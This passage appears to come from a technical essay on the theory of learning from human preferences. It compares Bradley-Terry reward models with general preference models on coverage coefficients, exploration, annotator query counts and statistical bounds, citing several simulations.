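The coverage coefficient in Wu and colleagues' theorem for fixed datasets is the largest ratio between the probability of a response pair under the reference policy and its frequency in the data. It is close to 1 if developers collect enough comparisons from the reference policy, but it can be enormous if the responses come from another model. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between a 7-billion-parameter and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, which means some response is at least e⁴⁵⁶ times more likely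 under one model than under the other.

They also cite earlier RLHF training in which the trained policy's probabilities averaged more than e²⁵ times those of the starting policy. Long responses make such ratios common, because small changes in the probability of each word multiply. Under the greedy theorems' assumptions, no ratio can exceed e^(1/β), so a ratio of e²⁵ would require β to be 0.04 or less. At β = 0.04, even the smallest exponential factor in the table is about 7 × 10¹⁰.

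Researchers have tested the greedy algorithm only in small simulations. Wu and colleagues used six possible responses, five-dimensional features and β between 1/3 and 1. Greedy and optimistic sampling converged at similar speeds, but greedy sampling had slightly higher regret. For general preferences, Ye and colleagues' exact method was too hard to implement, so the comparison used a simpler substitute that picks the second response by a small tournament.

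Wang, Hong and Wang ran a simulation with three prompts, three responses and direct rewards instead of comparisons. They varied the penalty strength β from 2 down to 0.0005. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than an exploration bonus when the penalty was strong or moderate, and higher regret when it was very weak. This supports the predicted trade-off, but a simulation with three responses doesn't include the case of a rare, excellent answer that a language model might almost never write.

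### Large rewards under Bradley-Terry

Under Bradley-Terry, however, comparisons provide little information about large reward gaps. In Wang, Liu and Jin's reduction, the number of annotator queries is proportional to 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward gaps. The value of 1/α² is about 26 for gaps up to 1, 23,000 for gaps up to 5, and 485 million for gaps up to 10.

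Wu and colleagues avoid this by restricting rewards, which caps every preference probability at 0.731. Their Bradley-Terry theorem therefore excludes any pair on which three quarters of annotators agree. With a wider reward range R, the limit on the policy ratio becomes e^(R/β). At β = 1, a range wide enough for a preference probability of 0.99 raises that limit from 2.7 to about 99.

The general theorem has no such restriction. Its unknowns are probabilities, so it allows unanimous preferences, and the learner never has to convert a win rate of 0.999 into a reward.

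Newer work removes the exponential dependence on the reward range while keeping the Bradley-Terry model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) does this by changing how the learner explores. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this line of work adds an exploration bonus and optimises preference regret, which measures shortfalls in win probability instead of reward. Win probability is an easier target than reward because reward gaps of 9 and 10 both mean a near-certain win, so confusing them adds almost no regret. Win probability is also the measure of success in the general preference model.

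### What still separates the two models

The theoretical gap in T and ε has closed. The remaining statistical gap is in the term log N, which appears in both sets of theorems. Suppose each free parameter for one prompt can take m values. With K responses, a reward has K − 1 free parameters and an unrestricted table has K(K − 1)/2, so log N is K/2 times larger for the table. For 1,000 responses, the table's bound on the number of comparisons is 500 times larger. This matches the toy example, because cutting an error by a factor of √(K/2) takes K/2 times as much data. A preference model with more structure can reduce this difference, but a better proof cannot remove it.

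Bradley-Terry is also still easier to compute with. The best policy for a fitted reward has an explicit formula, although sampling from it can be difficult. For general preferences, the theorems assume that the learner can solve the fitted game exactly in every round. Wu and colleagues did this by repeatedly substituting the current policy into the equilibrium equation, which worked in their simulations but need not work in general. On the cyclic table with a uniform reference policy, this iteration moves away from the equilibrium even when it starts nearby, whenever β is below about 0.17. Self-play methods with smaller steps can converge in this case, but the regret bound would have to account for their errors.

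Both sets of theorems assume that the class of candidate models is finite and contains the true model. The finiteness assumption is mostly for convenience, since standard arguments extend the results to many infinite classes. The second assumption is much stronger for Bradley-Terry than for a general class, because it requires a latent reward to exist. In the 0.9/0.8/0.7 cycle with β = 0.1, the policy from the fitted reward has an error of 0.19 against its worst opponent. A learner that kept using that policy would accumulate regret in proportion to the number of rounds T, reaching about 1,900 after 10,000 rounds. A general class can include the cycle, but if it is broad enough to include any preference table, the learner again needs enough comparisons to estimate every pair.
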